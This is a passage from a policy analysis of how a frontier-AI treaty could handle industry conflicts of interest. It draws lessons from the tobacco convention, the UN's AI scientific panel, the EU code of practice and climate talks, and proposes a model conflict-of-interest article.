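The committees that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol include industry experts. UNEP (2023) listed the protocol's assessment panels among five models for a new UN panel on chemicals and waste. Engineers from companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals helped identify which uses had substitutes, and governments then decided what to phase out. This worked well for solvents, partly because electronics companies had found other ways to clean circuit boards and could show others how. It worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that some growers wanted to keep using. Disputes over exemptions led to complaints about conflicts of interest among the experts.

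The electronics companies bought the harmful chemicals from others, so they could support a ban once they had a replacement. Their closest equivalents in AI are probably the banks, hospitals and security firms that use frontier models, rather than the developers. A bank that lets an AI agent move money wants to know whether the agent obeys instructions, and it can lose a lot if a safety test is too easy to pass. The experience with the Montreal Protocol is a good argument for including such users in writing the rules, but a much weaker one for including OpenAI or Google.

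Other bodies rely more on declarations of interest. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), experts disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews the disclosures. WHO discloses experts' interests before its meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes each expert's declaration form in a searchable database.

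Confidentiality may make people more candid, but outsiders then have to trust the committee. In 2011 critics discovered that an IPCC report on renewable energy had a Greenpeace employee among its lead authors, and that the most publicised figure came from a scenario he had helped to write. Campaigners can have conflicts too, and a rule covering only company money would have missed this one. The IPCC has also had problems that no declaration of interests would have caught. According to the IPCC's history of its rules, errors in its fourth assessment led to an outside review, after which it changed how it prepares reports and describes uncertainty. Tucker and colleagues think its worst problem with independence is that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

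WHO now gives people time to object to an expert before the expert starts work, but it did not always do so. During the 2009 flu pandemic, it kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and journalists later reported that experts who had helped write its earlier advice on flu drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the names and payments at the start.

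The EMA is the most open of the three, but experts can still take part after their interests are published. In March 2024 the EU's highest court overturned the refusal of a medicine for alcohol dependence because one of the experts consulted had worked on a rival product. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* cites a pharmaceuticals case to warn that AI companies will get decisions overturned in the same way if the EU's AI experts are not impartial. A recusal rule would therefore protect a regulator from the companies' legal challenges as well as from their influence. It should cover experts with ties to rivals, since Anthropic could reasonably object if a Google employee helped to block its model.

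### The UN's scientific panel on AI

For the UN panel, states required disclosure and decided little else. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC.

Four members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology companies, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now runs a Chinese research laboratory. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

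None of the four could sit on the EU's equivalent panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires members to be independent of every AI provider. They may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their impartiality, and they must declare other interests. ICCL doubted this would be enough, because companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. That may be true, but such widespread funding is also a reason not to make the rule much stricter. Abdalla and Abdalla found that about half the computer science professors they could check at four leading universities had received a grant or award from a company. A regulator that refused them all would lose many of the experts it needs to be independent of the companies.

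A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, while the final resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout their term. But the UN General Assembly did not say who should read the declarations, whether anyone should publish them, or when a member should step aside. It also allowed up to two members from the same employer. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise is useful against direct orders, but it does less about a researcher who has worked at a company for years and sincerely shares its view of the risks.

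According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution to get the panel started. The panel's leaders therefore have to write its procedures, whereas member states decide the IPCC's. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the British representative urged them to publish their working methods, and the Ukrainian representative objected that the Russian member's links to state institutions might create a conflict of interest.

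In its July report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Under the resolution, a frontier developer could also pay for the panel's work, as long as the contribution was public. The tobacco Guidelines would rule out such a donation from a cigarette company.

Tucker and colleagues criticised the report a week after it appeared. Besides the missing declarations of interest, they objected that it named the donors but not the amounts or conditions. They proposed that the panel should:

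- publish how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and handles disagreement
- publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside comments
- present competing views where members disagree
- publish members' declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal
- receive pooled funding and keep its scientific work separate from the UN office that runs its secretariat.

The last two would matter most for industry influence, and the last depends largely on the UN and its member states. The critics followed their own advice by disclosing that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The site that published them also disclosed that it had received Omidyar money.

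Some of the report's faults may have come from haste. At its launch, co-chair Maria Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on". Her description supports the complaint that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. It also suggests that the choice of members matters, because a group that seeks agreement gives each member, including company employees, some power to hold out against a finding. That power was limited, since the report says no member had to endorse every point.

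The UN's answers have been partial. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and it relies on the disclosure duty to keep members impartial. The lack of UN review helps with the worry about interference by the UN itself, but disclosure offers little reassurance when the public cannot read what members disclosed. Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) says that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after *Byline Times* reported that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations or a recusal rule since then. It still has time to do both before its next annual report, which its *Preliminary Report* page says is for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

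None of this shows that companies control the panel. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do. A panel they controlled would probably have been gentler. But few members had an obvious commercial reason to protect OpenAI. None works there, and only one works for Microsoft, which owns a large stake in it. An equally blunt brief about Google or Microsoft would be better evidence of independence.

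The UN has also given technology executives seats on a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which it convened with its telecommunications agency in July 2026. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs the commission. Its members include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams. Strict rules for the scientific panel would not apply to this commission, just as strict rules for health ministries did not stop cigarette companies from visiting trade ministries.

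### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a closer test of premise 4, because its drafters had to write detailed safety rules for frontier models. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code sets out how they can show they have done so. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, now the UN panel's other co-chair, led one of the working groups.

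The companies did not write the text, but they had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They could comment on drafts and attend the large meetings like other participants, and the experts who led the drafting also held separate workshops for them. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access, since civil society groups had far fewer chances to talk to the drafters directly.

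The European Commission had defended the workshops from the start, arguing that the code was mainly addressed to model providers and that all participants would be able to see the minutes. The first reason justifies asking companies whether a test is feasible, but not giving them a private discussion of how strict the code should be, and the workshops did not clearly separate the two. Minutes help, but a campaigner who reads them afterwards has missed the chance to correct a misleading claim while the drafters were listening.

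The workshops' effect on the code is hard to judge because the US government was also pressing the EU to soften it, and some European companies wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. The final version still calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta had the same access but refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act.

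Signing the code was voluntary, so the drafters had a reason to write something companies would accept, and a rule excluding those companies would have been awkward. A treaty carried out through national law would need information from developers but not their signatures. The AI Act already shows how to get that information. It lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and obtain access to a model to evaluate it, whether or not the company has signed the code.

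Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a government or international body that has such powers and enough skilled staff to use them. It is not yet true for most governments, which would have to share a technical body or rely on the few states that can already examine frontier models. The leading developers are based in some of those states.

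## Whether states with a stake in the industry would join and comply

A treaty can bind the leading AI developers only through their home governments, mainly the United States and China. Premise 5 is that these governments would join and comply. Their record on tobacco is not encouraging. China joined the tobacco convention without restraining its own cigarette company, and the United States never ratified it.

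### China, Japan and the United States in the tobacco convention

China ratified the tobacco convention in 2005, though its government owns the China National Tobacco Corporation. The company sold 47% of the world's cigarettes in 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Companies*. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration both runs the company and regulates the industry. The company produced about $244 billion in profit and tax in 2025, roughly 7% of national government revenue, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*. In 2022, its payments to the central government almost equalled the defence budget.

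The Article 5.3 Guidelines, published by WHO, advise governments to separate the management of a state-owned tobacco company from tobacco policy, but do not recommend selling the company. Under the guidelines, a state without a tobacco company should not invest in one, while a state that already owns one need only ensure that its investment does not stop it from fully carrying out the convention.

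China's tobacco monopoly also helps set health policy on smoking, according to The Examination's *China Tobacco by the numbers*. NDTV reports that cigarette consumption rose 39% in China between 2003 and 2023 and fell 26.4% in the rest of the world. A packet costs about $3, a third of the American price. The share of Chinese people who smoke has fallen over the past 13 years, so tobacco control there has not failed completely. But the government has kept its income from growing sales since joining the convention.

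Japanese law requires the government to keep more than a third of the shares in Japan Tobacco. The finance ministry holds those shares and also administers the law on the tobacco business. Japan ratified the tobacco convention early, but only after its negotiators had helped to soften the text so much that Japan needed no new legislation.

The US government owns no cigarette company. It signed the convention in 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco anyway, and adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2005 to about 11% in 2023. The difficulty of getting any treaty through the Senate may therefore explain the failure to ratify as much as tobacco does. A treaty on frontier models would face the same difficulty.

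Governments with smaller tobacco interests have had similar trouble. In Bangladesh, senior officials have sat on the board of British American Tobacco's local company. Interviewees in *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* said these included officials from the industry and agriculture ministries. One former director went on to chair the national revenue board. Ethiopia, whose government owned the country's only cigarette maker, signed the convention in 2004 and took ten years to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* attributes the delay partly to that ownership.

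The Ethiopian government eventually sold its stake to Japan Tobacco's international arm in 2017 for $1 billion, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*, which suggests that the government may have needed the money as well as wanting to honour the convention. Because the Japanese state owns part of Japan Tobacco, it now has a share of the profit from Ethiopian smokers.

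### Why a rival's decision matters more for AI

Most tobacco measures benefit the country that adopts them, whatever its neighbours do. Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to raise their tobacco tax. Raising its own tax is worth 4 points to a country, mainly in better health and extra revenue. Its neighbour's increase is worth 1 point to it, because fewer cheap cigarettes cross the border. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's points first and B's second.

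| Tobacco tax (invented numbers) | B raises its tax | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A raises its tax** | 5, 5 | 4, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

A gains 4 points by raising its tax whether or not B does the same, so it does not need a promise from B. If A owned a cigarette company and lost 5 points of profit because of the tax, raising it would leave A 1 point worse off, whatever B did. China's difficulty with tobacco is similar, because it comes from the government's own finances rather than from fear of a rival.

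Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that A and B are rivals, each deciding whether to limit the training of frontier models. Each limit makes a serious accident less likely everywhere, which is worth 3 points to each country. A country that adopts a limit loses 2 points from slower growth. If it is the only one to adopt a limit, it also loses 3 points to the other country, which takes the lead.

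| Limit on frontier AI (invented numbers) | B limits | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **A does not** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both countries would prefer 4 points each to 0. But A does better by carrying on whether B limits (6 rather than 4) or carries on (0 rather than −2). B faces the same choice, so without an agreement neither limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

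A treaty could change the result by punishing a party that broke the limit. With a 3-point penalty, A would get only 3 by cheating on B and would do better to comply. Cutting off advanced chips, as Belfield proposes, would be a penalty of this kind. It would be easier to use against China than against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

The table also depends on how dangerous the governments think frontier AI is. If each limit were worth 6 points to both countries instead of 3, A would gain a point by limiting, whether or not B did too. A gains from limiting only when each limit is worth more than 5 points. Two governments that agree about their rivalry could therefore still disagree about a treaty, if only one of them thinks frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify limits.

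Alternatively, one country's limit might achieve nothing alone, because a single uncontrolled system anywhere could harm everyone. Suppose two limits together are worth 8 points to each country and one limit is worth nothing. Each country would then get 6 points if both limited and only 3 if it alone broke away, so neither would want to cheat. But a country that limited alone would end up at −5, so each would want to inspect the other's data centres before agreeing. Inspections might be enough for a treaty in this case, whereas a treaty in the prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

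### Safety measures that pay off at home

It would be wrong to conclude that no country has a reason to act first. Some AI safety measures benefit the country that adopts them even if its rivals do nothing:

- Protecting models from theft keeps them away from rivals, so competition is a reason to do it.
- Testing whether AI agents obey instructions and report honestly protects the hospitals, banks and government offices that use them.
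- Requiring companies to report serious incidents helps other organisations in the country avoid the same failure.
- Strengthening power grids and other vital systems against AI-assisted attacks also works against attackers who use foreign models.

Safeguards against misuse fall somewhere in between. A country can stop its own companies' models from helping someone build a weapon, but the same person may be able to download a foreign model that lacks those safeguards.

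Governments have already acted on some of this without a worldwide treaty. Tucker and colleagues mention the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. A convention could begin with such measures, as the tobacco convention drew on laws that some countries already had, but it would add less because many governments would have adopted them anyway. The measures that most need a treaty are those a country would lose out by adopting alone, such as a cap on training, a compulsory delay before release or a ban on AI systems that develop their own successors without human direction.

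### What governments want from AI

A government can want its AI companies to succeed for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations, so defence ministries do not want a rival to have better models. Finance ministries hope AI will raise growth. A limit that reduced the value of AI companies would also hurt pension funds and tax receipts. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, a chipmaker in the AI supply chain.

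American officials have been open about the rivalry. The United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Although the panel can only write reports, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it an overreach and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports.

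A government that objects to a panel on these grounds is very unlikely to accept binding limits from a UN treaty, although it might accept some that it negotiated directly with China. China voted for the panel and urged it to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity. China gave up little by voting for the panel, so the vote is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own models.

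Yet both governments have acted against their companies' wishes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to export its Fable and Mythos models or give any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

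The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The department ended the suspension on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Tucker and colleagues criticise the government for imposing and reversing the suspension entirely at its own discretion.

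On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

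People in the Chinese industry had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, and they may have won a concession. In July, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, but the October draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese developers could go on selling abroad. But the government may have wanted the exemption too, since it gains influence when other countries rely on Chinese models.

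These cases are good evidence against the idea that governments simply do what their AI companies want. The American case is also evidence that a government can enforce a rule on frontier models, because Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. But officials in both countries were trying to control what foreigners could obtain. Neither measure limited what a company could train at home, a limit that a treaty on frontier AI might require.

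The United States and China have made a small start on cooperation. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

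An incident channel requires little of either country and gives neither a lead, so rivals can agree on it fairly easily. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two presidents also seem to judge the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If that difference is real, the two governments would put different numbers in the second table.

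### Leaving the treaty

Governments that join a treaty can usually leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year term for an agreement between China and NATO members to cap the computing power used in training. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could withdraw sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

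Finke arrived at four months by imagining a country outside the agreement that had just obtained enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties could free themselves from the cap before that country overtook them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

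The tobacco convention requires a year's notice before withdrawal, but the length of notice matters much less there than in an AI agreement, because a government that left would mainly harm its own smokers. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would be restricting its companies while its rival did not, and would probably leave as well. The damage could also be permanent, because a government that rejoined later could not easily undo what its companies had learned from training a more capable model.

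Extraordinary-events clauses have not prevented disputed withdrawals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise its departure.

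The Paris Agreement on climate change lets countries withdraw without giving a reason. The United States left it, rejoined, and then gave notice that it would leave again. A president who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty might join an AI agreement without a Senate vote, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but the next president could leave just as easily.

Most of the treaties that Finke surveys have kept nearly all their members. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. A government that wants to keep its reputation may prefer to stay in a treaty and cheat, so an AI agreement would need inspections even if it had no exit clause. Finke assumes that parties could not switch off each other's AI development and expects reputation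 to be the main reason to comply. Reputation seems a weak safeguard when governments regard AI as vital to their security.

### What a treaty could do without the United States or China

The tobacco convention could achieve most of its aims without the United States, because most smokers live elsewhere. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. By the UN panel's figures, a treaty without the United States could cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and one that also lacked China about a tenth. Such a treaty could resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose 95 signatories include no state with nuclear weapons.

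The remaining states could still set conditions for selling AI models in their markets, as the EU does. A developer might then apply the same safeguards everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, or it might keep its best model out of those countries. The states could also share a body of experts to test models and investigate incidents, since few of them could afford a good one alone.

Some of them have influence over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use. Their governments could refuse to supply countries that rejected the treaty, but both rely on the United States for defence and are unlikely to threaten it over AI. Even a successful treaty of this kind would not control how American and Chinese companies trained models or used them internally.

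Drafters could instead provide that no limit on training would bind anyone until both the United States and China had ratified it. Neither country would then have to limit training alone, which removes the worst outcome in the second table. But either could block the limit by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among them, and both have signed, but thirty years later neither has ratified.

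Drafters would be safer attaching this condition only to the limits that depend on rivals. Duties that benefit a state at home, such as protecting models and reporting incidents, could take effect earlier among willing states. Drafters would also have to decide how much to concede to attract the United States, which got much of what it wanted on private companies in the Council of Europe's treaty but still has not ratified it.

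### Why excluding companies would not be enough

An exclusion rule limits how companies can influence officials, but it does not change what the officials want. Suppose a defence official opposes a cap on training because a rival might overtake the country. The official owns no AI shares, has never met a lobbyist and does not want a job in the industry. A rule modelled on the Article 5.3 Guidelines would give no grounds for excluding this official, even though the official's advice would be what the companies wanted.

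Tucker and colleagues similarly think the UN panel needs independence from states as well as from industry. Refusing company money would not stop governments from choosing sympathetic members or influencing what the panel studies.

A government could follow the Guidelines' advice on state-owned companies and keep decisions about the safety of AI models away from the departments that buy the models or promote the industry. Separation would probably be harder for AI than for tobacco, because a safety regulator would need the help of security agencies, which know a great deal about cyberattacks. Opponents of a limit on AI can also say that it would weaken the army, an objection that a health minister arguing for a tobacco tax doesn't face. The cabinet would still have to choose between the departments, however well the government separated them.

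Premise 5 is therefore implausible at present for binding limits on training, mainly because of the United States. It is more plausible for incident reporting and protection against theft, which governments have reasons to support even while they compete. The prospects for limits would improve if both governments came to see the danger as worse than losing their lead, or if each could check that the other was complying.

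## What a conflict-of-interest article for frontier AI could say

Premise 6 is that drafters can write a rule that excludes the right people. One way to test this is to try writing one. Besides the tobacco convention, drafters could learn from negotiations on climate change, plastics and pandemics, where negotiators have also had to decide what to do about companies with a lot to lose.

### How other negotiations treated interested companies

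The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) has no equivalent of Article 5.3, and fossil-fuel companies attend its COPs in large numbers. At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted at least 1,773 fossil-fuel lobbyists, according to Global Witness's *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. Only Azerbaijan, Brazil and Türkiye sent larger delegations.

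For anyone drafting a rule, how the lobbyists got in matters more than how many there were. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* reports that nearly 70% had government-issued badges and 339 were registered as state negotiators. A rule covering only outside observers would have missed all of these lobbyists. About 15% of all participants did not disclose whom they worked for, and over 90% of that group also had government-issued badges.

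The UNFCCC secretariat has since asked for more disclosure, but mainly from observers. Since COP30, in 2025, observers have been able to state who paid for their attendance and declare that they support the convention's aims. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* says that these declarations are optional and that the published list of participants shows who declined, though Efficacy News' *Experts Call for Big Tobacco and Big Polluters to Be Barred* describes the declarations as compulsory. Government delegates are not asked for them. At COP30, 54% of people in national delegations gave no type of affiliation or a vague one such as "Guest", according to Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30*.

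More than 1,600 fossil-fuel lobbyists still came to COP30. That was fewer than in Baku, but their share of participants rose by 12%, to one in 25, according to the Irish Examiner's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*.

In June 2026 governments and observers held the climate talks' first open dialogue on integrity, including conflicts of interest. Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026), a statement on behalf of environmental groups, asked governments to make the same disclosures compulsory for their own delegates. The draft conclusions, in UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), ask governments only to nominate legally qualified people and to check their delegations carefully.

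Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) reports that official negotiating teams at COP31 in November included 31 people from companies and associations with records of obstructing climate policy. The coalition counted only the most obstructive groups this time, so its figures cannot show whether the total number of lobbyists fell.

Disclosure has probably had some effect, because campaigners use the published lists to embarrass governments. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) credits this kind of pressure with reducing the number of lobbyists that EU governments brought. But Italy's delegation included 50 fossil-fuel representatives, up from 12 a year earlier, according to a count in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026).

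Some of the UNFCCC's expert committees have stricter rules. For example, members of the body that supervises carbon credits under the Paris Agreement must disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. *Who controls COP30?* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that such rules usually don't specify who verifies the disclosures or what happens to members who don't comply.

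The negotiations on a plastics treaty had no conflict-of-interest policy, according to the campaign group Break Free From Plastic. IPS reports that campaigners counted 143 fossil-fuel and chemical lobbyists at the third session, then 196, 220 and 234 at later ones. At least 19 of the 234 were in national delegations, according to The Indian Panorama's *Plastics Treaty*. The session with 234 lobbyists, in August 2025, ended without a treaty because governments disagreed about limits on plastic production and about funding for developing countries. The lobbyists may have contributed to this, but some of the governments that opposed production limits are large oil producers with their own reasons to oppose them.

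The WHO pandemic agreement is a more awkward precedent for an AI exclusion rule, because WHO's members had already adopted an industry clause, Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention, and chose not to repeat it. Early in the talks, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted businesses to take part (Dentico and Naik, 2022, *Who Gets To Sit At The Table in Pandemic Treaty Negotiations?*). Under the final text (WHO, 2025), governments are to involve "relevant stakeholders" in planning and decision-making, a term defined only by reference to WHO's constitution and existing rules. The articles on research, manufacturing, supply and public participation contain nothing like Article 5.3.

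The agreement also depends on drug companies. In a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO are to offer it about 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce, at least half of that free.

Dentico and Naik, who campaigned against drug companies' involvement, expected governments to object that these companies, unlike tobacco companies, save lives. They replied that drug companies also put profit first and have paid huge sums to settle claims of bribery and fraud. This is a reasonable argument for safeguards, but it did not persuade governments to exclude the companies. Governments want AI too, so the pandemic agreement is probably a better guide than the tobacco convention to how they would respond to a proposal to exclude AI developers entirely.

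WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its members approved in 2016, sets general rules for its dealings with outside bodies. Under these rules, WHO refuses to deal with tobacco and arms companies, or with anyone who works to further the tobacco industry's interests. It checks other companies for conflicts of interest before working with them. It can treat a charity or university as a company if companies have enough influence over it, through money or a say in its decisions. The rules apply only to WHO's own dealings, so they would not stop a government from putting a drug company executive in its delegation.

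### A model article

The article below is an illustration that no government has proposed, and its thresholds and time limits are invented. It excludes companies only from decisions where their interests are clearly opposed to the public's, and relies on disclosure for other decisions.

1. "Covered companies" are bodies that train frontier AI models, including state-owned bodies; companies that sell them at least $1 billion of chips or cloud computing a year; and investors that hold at least $1 billion of their shares. "Affiliates" are third parties that act on a covered company's instructions or get at least 20% of their income from covered companies, counting free computing at its market price.
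2. Parties shall keep covered companies and affiliates out of decisions on how safe a model must be before training or release, on who tests it and who has the burden of proof, and on penalties and liability. Companies and affiliates may comment in writing and at public hearings. Parties shall publish these comments, except for details that would help an attacker, and broadcast their open sessions.
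3. No party shall give a place or badge in its delegation to anyone whom a covered company or affiliate employs or pays.
4. Delegates, and officials and experts who work on the decisions in clause 2, shall publish their financial interests and their jobs and funding from the past five years. They shall sell any shares in covered companies, except those in diversified funds, and step aside until they have done so.
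5. Parties shall publish the date, participants and subject of every meeting about frontier AI rules between a covered company or affiliate and a minister, official or member of parliament. They may withhold security details, but not the fact that the meeting took place.
6. Executives and lobbyists who leave a covered company shall wait two years before working on the decisions in clause 2, and officials who worked on them shall wait two years before lobbying for one. Engineers may join a regulator at once but shall step aside from decisions about their former employer for two years. If they leave for a covered company, they shall first wait six months on full pay.
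7. Research groups that advise parties shall publish all money, computing and access to models that they receive from covered companies and affiliates, with any conditions.
8. Parties shall require developers to supply test results, training details and incident reports, and to give officials access to models before release. They shall punish false reports.
9. An independent office shall check declarations, hear complaints from anyone and publish its findings. A party that breaks clause 3 shall lose its vote, and its power to block a consensus, until it corrects its delegation.

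| Clause | Tobacco source | Change for AI | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | The convention's one-line definition of the industry; the Guidelines' extension to third parties | Adds suppliers, investors and a test of funding | A company sends its think tank instead |
| 2. Exclusion | The Guidelines' advice to refuse the industry's drafts | Covers only three kinds of decision | Legislators copy lobbyists' text, as in Slovenia |
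| 3. Delegations | The Guidelines' advice against sending industry employees | Binds governments and covers every badge they issue | Lobbyists enter on government badges, as in Baku |
| 4. Personal interests | The Guidelines' advice that officials declare and give up interests | Adds outside experts; exempts diversified funds | The public cannot read declarations, as with the UN's AI panel |
| 5. Meetings | The Guidelines' advice to publish records of contact | Covers parliament; protects security details | Officials hide meetings, as at the European Commission |
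| 6. Job moves | Uganda's two-year wait | Has lighter terms for engineers | Officials try to please a future employer |
| 7. Research funding | The Guidelines' advice that companies report donations | Makes recipients report too; counts computing | Advisers depend on a company without anyone knowing |
| 8. Information | Article 10 and the Guidelines' reporting advice | Adds access to unreleased models | Regulators exclude companies and then know too little |
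| 9. Compliance | None, since the convention has no penalty | Adds checks and a penalty | Nothing happens after a breach |

The thresholds in clause 1 are in dollars because percentages would miss some of the largest interests. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, an investor could own $49 billion of it and still be below a 5% threshold. A threshold based on a percentage of a supplier's revenue could similarly miss Amazon, which sells so much else that its cloud sales to developers could be a small share of its revenue. The dollar thresholds would also cover large fund managers, who mostly hold shares for their clients. That seems acceptable, since the main effect would be to keep their staff off delegations. BlackRock, one such fund manager, was on France's delegation at COP31, according to the *Guardian* report that Anderson cites.

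A pledge that Transparency International wrote for the climate talks is a partial model for clause 3. The organization's *COP30 talks at risk* asks governments to keep people with direct ties to polluting industries out of their delegations and to publish complete lists of delegates before the conference. But a government can decline to sign a pledge, so clause 9 adds a penalty that is deliberately modest and easy to apply. The office would have to establish only who employs or pays a delegate, not whether the delegate influenced the talks.

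Clause 2 is harder to apply because a developer could use a permitted meeting about security to argue against a proposed safety test. Clause 5 would at least make the meeting public.

### Four hard cases

An official who drafts safety tests might have $300,000 in a diversified fund, with a quarter of it invested in covered companies. If a strict test reduced those companies' value by 4%, the official would lose $3,000. Clause 4 exempts this interest because almost everyone with a private pension has a similar one. A colleague who used to work for a developer and still has $2 million of its shares would lose $80,000. The colleague would have to sell the shares but might be unable to, because employees of private companies can often sell their shares only when the company allows it. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets, would not help, since the colleague would know which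 shares the trustee was unable to sell. A colleague who could not sell would have to step aside, perhaps for years. That is the right result, but the regulator would lose someone who knows how developers test their models.

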